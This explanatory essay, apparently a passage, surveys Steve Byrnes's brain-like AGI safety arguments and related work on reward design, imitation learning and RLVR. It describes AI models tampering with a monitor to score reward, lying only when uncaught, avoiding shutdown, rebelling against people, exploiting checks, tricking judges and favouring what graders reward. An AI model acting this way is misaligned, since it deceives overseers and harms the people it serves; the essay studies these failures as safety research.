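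The theory depends on the cortex learning nearly everything from scratch, which many scientists dispute. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents, because they think the cortex contains innate, specialised modules. If they are right, some of what makes people decent may be built into the cortex, the part that Byrnes's design leaves blank.

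Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, to find out which signals produce which behaviour. He thinks this would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He warns that engineers might not know how to steer a superintelligence even if they fully understood how the brain steers itself.

### A neocortex without drives

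Jeff Hawkins, founder of the neuroscience company Numenta, also separates a learned neocortex from an older brain that produces drives, but he finds the division reassuring. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that a machine with the equivalent of a neocortex would not want to survive or dominate anyone, because those desires come from the older brain. He compares the neocortex's model of the world to a map, which has no goals of its own, whether a general uses it to plan an attack or a trader uses it to plan a journey.

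Hawkins is right that engineers can leave out hunger and fear, but a model of the world, like a map, does nothing until somebody uses it, and developers want machines that act. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward is always 0, it will make random moves for ever. To get useful work from a machine neocortex, engineers would have to replace the missing drives with something else. A machine told to maximise a factory's output would have a reason to avoid being switched off, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, even if it had no fear of death. Hawkins's argument is therefore weaker for a machine that carries out long projects by itself than for one that only predicts.

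Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about copying part of a brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered whether researchers should try to emulate a whole human brain, partly because the emulation might keep a person's motives. He worried that they would learn enough along the way to build "neuromorphic" AI first. He used the term for a system based on partly understood principles of the brain, not for a kind of chip. Such a system could be highly capable but have neither a real person's motives nor a design that anyone fully understood.

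Byrnes's main fear is that researchers will work out how the cortex learns before they work out how the hypothalamus makes people kind. They would then be able to build a system that learns like the cortex without knowing how to make it kind.

### Goals written as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, seems at first to avoid reward altogether. The agent has a model of the world and a set of observations that it "expects" to make, and it acts to bring them about. A common form of the theory scores each plan by

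score = expected information gain + E[ log P(o) ]

Here o is what the agent will observe if it follows the plan, and P(o) is the probability its designers have given to that observation, which is higher for observations they prefer. The first term makes the agent curious. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston and colleagues imagine networks in which people and machines of this kind share their beliefs about the world.

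The second term acts as a reward. Suppose a hospital agent's designers give a probability of 0.9 to seeing "patient well" on a monitor and 0.1 to seeing "patient ill". Each reading's score is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.11 for "patient well" and −2.30 for "patient ill". A treatment with a 70% chance of producing the good reading has an expected score of −0.76. Tampering with the monitor has a 99% chance of producing that reading, so its expected score is −0.13. The agent will therefore tamper unless it expects to learn much more from the treatment.

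The designers could state their preference in terms of the patient's real condition instead of the monitor's readings. The agent's model would then have to represent good health correctly. Everitt and colleagues met the same difficulty when they applied reward to an agent's beliefs. Active inference gives an agent explicit beliefs and a reason to reduce its uncertainty, and both could be useful for safety, but designers still have to decide what the agent should prefer.

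*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, describes several ways neuroscience could help make AI safer, including copying the robustness of animal senses, training AI systems on brain recordings, using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks, and working out what the brain's training signals are. Engineers could use most of these ideas without building a brain-like AGI.

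The proposals would solve different problems, though. Brain recordings might make a vision system harder to fool, but they would not affect what an agent uses its vision for. Research on training signals is much more relevant to an agent's motivation. Detailed models of the cortex could even make agents less safe if they helped someone build the capable learner that Byrnes fears before anyone had a suitable reward function for it.

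### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that to found a company and run it well for years, an AI would have to find one of the few courses of action that work among an astronomical number that do not. This could not happen by chance, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions.

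Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people, who already know how to do such things, or it may search for actions that achieve its goal, through reinforcement learning, planning or both. He calls the second consequentialism.

A search of this kind ranks actions only by its objective, so anything the objective omits has no effect on which action is chosen. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* repeats a story about a student who evolved programs to play a form of noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One program learned to make moves so far away that its opponents crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes argues that, in the same way, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying" if the reward depends on what a supervisor notices.

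Byrnes calls an agent "ruthless" if it has no concern for people except as a means to something else. Such an agent need not pursue its reward perfectly or want only one thing. He says an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Turner and others have pointed out that reward need not become an agent's goal. Byrnes answers that the agent would still be ruthless unless its actual goals included people's welfare, and he sees no reason why they would.

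He also rejects the idea that laws and markets would keep such an AI under control. It would cooperate as long as cooperation benefited it, but a group of AIs that could run the world without people would no longer need to cooperate with them.

A ruthless system is dangerous only if it also has broad abilities, long-term goals and something to gain from harming people. A chess program optimizes only for winning, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips.

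A commenter on one of his later essays argues that developers could remove the gain by making an AI strongly averse to risk. Suppose the AI values x units of resources at 1 − e^(−x), which rises quickly and then levels off at 1. Cooperating brings it 1 unit for certain, which it values at 0.63. Rebelling brings it either a million units or nothing, with equal probability, and it values that gamble at 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates, whatever it wants the resources for. But it would rebel if its chance of success rose above 63%, so developers would have to offer it more resources for cooperating as it became more powerful. They would also need a way to make sure that training produced this attitude to risk.

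### Copying what makes people kind

According to Byrnes, people also choose their actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. *Reward Function Design* therefore treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a suitable reward function exists. Byrnes thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that the people trying hardest to build reinforcement learning agents are not looking for it.

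One of the two general plans in *My AGI safety research* (2025) is to work out how these instincts work and give an AI something similar. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two of them. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good, and bad when the friend suffers. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when the friend is pleased with them. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Approval Reward is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes would leave out of an AI the reversed versions of these drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

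An AI with only Sympathy Reward might try to maximise pleasure by force, for instance by drugging everybody. Adding Approval Reward could restrain such an AI, because in people this reward seems to produce pride in being honest and respecting what others want. Byrnes finds the combined effect of the two rewards hard to predict, and he describes several ways the combination could fail.

The AI might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria. It might also sympathise too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

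The AI's honesty might also depend on a fear of being caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he often imagines somebody finding out. An AI that could lie with no chance of discovery might have nothing to stop it. But people sometimes care how they would look to a fictional character, who can never catch them, so pride may survive without supervision. Byrnes was undecided for a long time about how serious this problem is.

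Continual learning makes safety harder to ensure. Suppose an innate circuit keeps labelling the AI's actions as good or bad. As the world changes, the circuit will eventually label an action wrongly, and the AI will learn from the wrong label. If engineers switch off the labels once the AI behaves well, its concepts will keep changing, and what it learned earlier may lose its meaning. Byrnes leans towards leaving the labels on, which is the arrangement that evolved in people.

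He admits that this is far from a complete plan with tests. The human example is encouraging, but humans have roughly equal power and depend on one another, and some people grow up ruthless even in loving families.

### Where language models get their abilities

Byrnes thinks language models do not fit this picture because they learn by imitation. During pretraining, a model that learns to predict what people write also learns to write it. People do not learn like this. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join it unless they want ice cream. A pretrained model simply does what people do in similar circumstances, so it picks up their ordinary decency along with their skills.

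In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that most of a language model's abilities still come from pretraining. He measures each training stage by how much it raises the chance of success, counting each doubling as one bit. Suppose a network with random weights has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of writing a certain proof, pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. Pretraining then contributes about 322 bits and RLVR about 10.

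A model also learns slowly from RLVR for the computation used. In pretraining, a 10,000-word text that teaches the model one bit per word provides 10,000 bits. An RLVR attempt of the same length, graded only as a pass or fail, provides at most one bit. Byrnes says that even if RLVR took half of the computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

Byrnes also offers some less theoretical evidence. RLVR usually puts no pressure on a model to keep its chain of thought readable, so heavy training should gradually turn it into something like code. Chains of thought are sometimes odd, but people can still mostly read them. He also cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that models without RLVR, given perhaps a thousand attempts, could generally solve the same problems as models with it.

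In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues report that longer training let a model solve problems that the original never solved, however often it tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new kind of reasoning. If a problem needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training that raises that rate to 95% gives it a 36% chance of success, even though it could already get each step right some of the time. He warns that all these studies used older, open models, so their results may not apply to the best current ones.

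The amount of information a training stage adds is a poor guide to how dangerous the stage is. A commenter noted that a model needs many bits to store facts about bakeries and perhaps very few to store its goals, and Byrnes largely agreed. By Byrnes's measure, raising a model's chance of cheating from 1% to 64% takes only six bits. RLVR could therefore contribute a small part of a model's knowledge and still determine much of how the model uses it.

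His *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) in fact links each kind of training to its own faults.

| Training | What it favours | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | what people would write | any human vice |
| Human ratings | answers that people like | flattery |
| Automatic checks (RLVR) | passing the check | exploiting the check by any means |
| Ratings by another model | answers that the judge accepts | tricking the judge |

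Byrnes's example of the first fault is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 said it was jealous and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He says its training involved no reinforcement learning. He puts the 2026 Hugging Face attack in the third row. That placement fits the agents' search for a passing score better than it fits their cooperation.

### Discoveries and a missed invention

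Byrnes does not see language models as a safe route to superintelligence. He argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. In his view, either language models will keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, or developers will find a way to make them rely on consequentialism, which will make them ruthless by default. He expects the first outcome, followed by a new kind of AI that works more like the brain. He forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily fall outside that range.

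The mathematics of late 2026 is a hard test for the claim that imitation dominates, because AI produced or helped to produce answers that nobody had and that no model could have copied from people. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At the start of December, an internal Anthropic model found a five-page counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026). Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

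Byrnes could reply that the models still built their answers from human ideas. Discussing earlier results in July, he said that mathematicians who knew the background could absorb a new AI proof quickly, without years of study. AlphaZero, by contrast, developed its own deep understanding of Go in about three days of training. OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions fits his account in one respect. The outside experts who accepted it said that it rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

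Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, draws a related distinction between human understanding, which he considers the real product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs, which he considers a residue. He wrote in August, before the largest results, but those results need not change his view, since a proof can be correct and still leave people with much to understand.

Even so, the discoveries rule out any version of Byrnes's claim that limits language models to small steps beyond their training data. They do not show how much RLVR contributed. Mathematics has both a vast human literature and exact checking, and Byrnes expected language models to do best where they had both. One way to measure RLVR's contribution would be to give a current model many attempts at the same problems before and after RLVR. A commenter asked in July whether anybody had tried this with a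 leading 2026 model, and nobody in the discussion cited such a test.

Models did much worse at inventing a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human method that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Training results can be measured, so a checkable goal was not enough for the models to invent a method as good as the human one.

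This supports Byrnes's doubts about open-ended discovery, but not his opinion that language models will never be able to do it. Running an experiment takes far more resources than checking a proof, so the models had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

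### Would the human part last?

Victor Levoso, replying to Byrnes's February essay, argued that optimists have a better answer than the one Byrnes gives them. A language model could become a real goal-seeker through reinforcement learning and still keep human-like aims, because it started by imitating people. People are goal-seekers too, and their social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. If a model could imitate the whole process by which people invent things, it might acquire those instincts too.

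Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity developed new sciences over its history, but he thinks today's models could not do the same. He argues that notes alone would not be enough, because understanding a new field takes time. If people who had never seen linear algebra worked on inventing it one after another, for an hour each, none of them would have time to absorb the earlier notes and add anything.

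The models would therefore have to keep updating their weights. They would need a reliable standard for deciding which new ideas to learn, or their errors would build up. That standard would act as an objective and would eventually matter more than the original human text. *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) adds that any such learning would come from the program that selects the data and updates the weights, not from imitation.

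If each round of training replaced 10% of the influence of everything before it, pretraining would retain only 0.5% of its influence after 50 rounds.

Another commenter thought it more likely than not that careful training could preserve a good character in an AI of roughly human ability, but was less sure about a superintelligence. Developers could add new examples of good character in every round. In the same calculation, if these made up half of each round's new data, their share would settle at 50% instead of shrinking towards zero.

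But even if they make up a large share of the data, they may not have much control over behaviour. In Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to cheat, ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversation but not as an agent. A model could likewise learn to be kind when it recognises character training and to pursue the objective everywhere else.

Byrnes says he cannot calculate how quickly a model loses what it learned from people during reinforcement learning. Developers could measure this by testing saved versions of a model from two long training runs, one with character training mixed in throughout and one without it. Højmark and colleagues have done something close to the test without character training on o3, and its preference for whatever it believed graders rewarded tended to grow as training went on.
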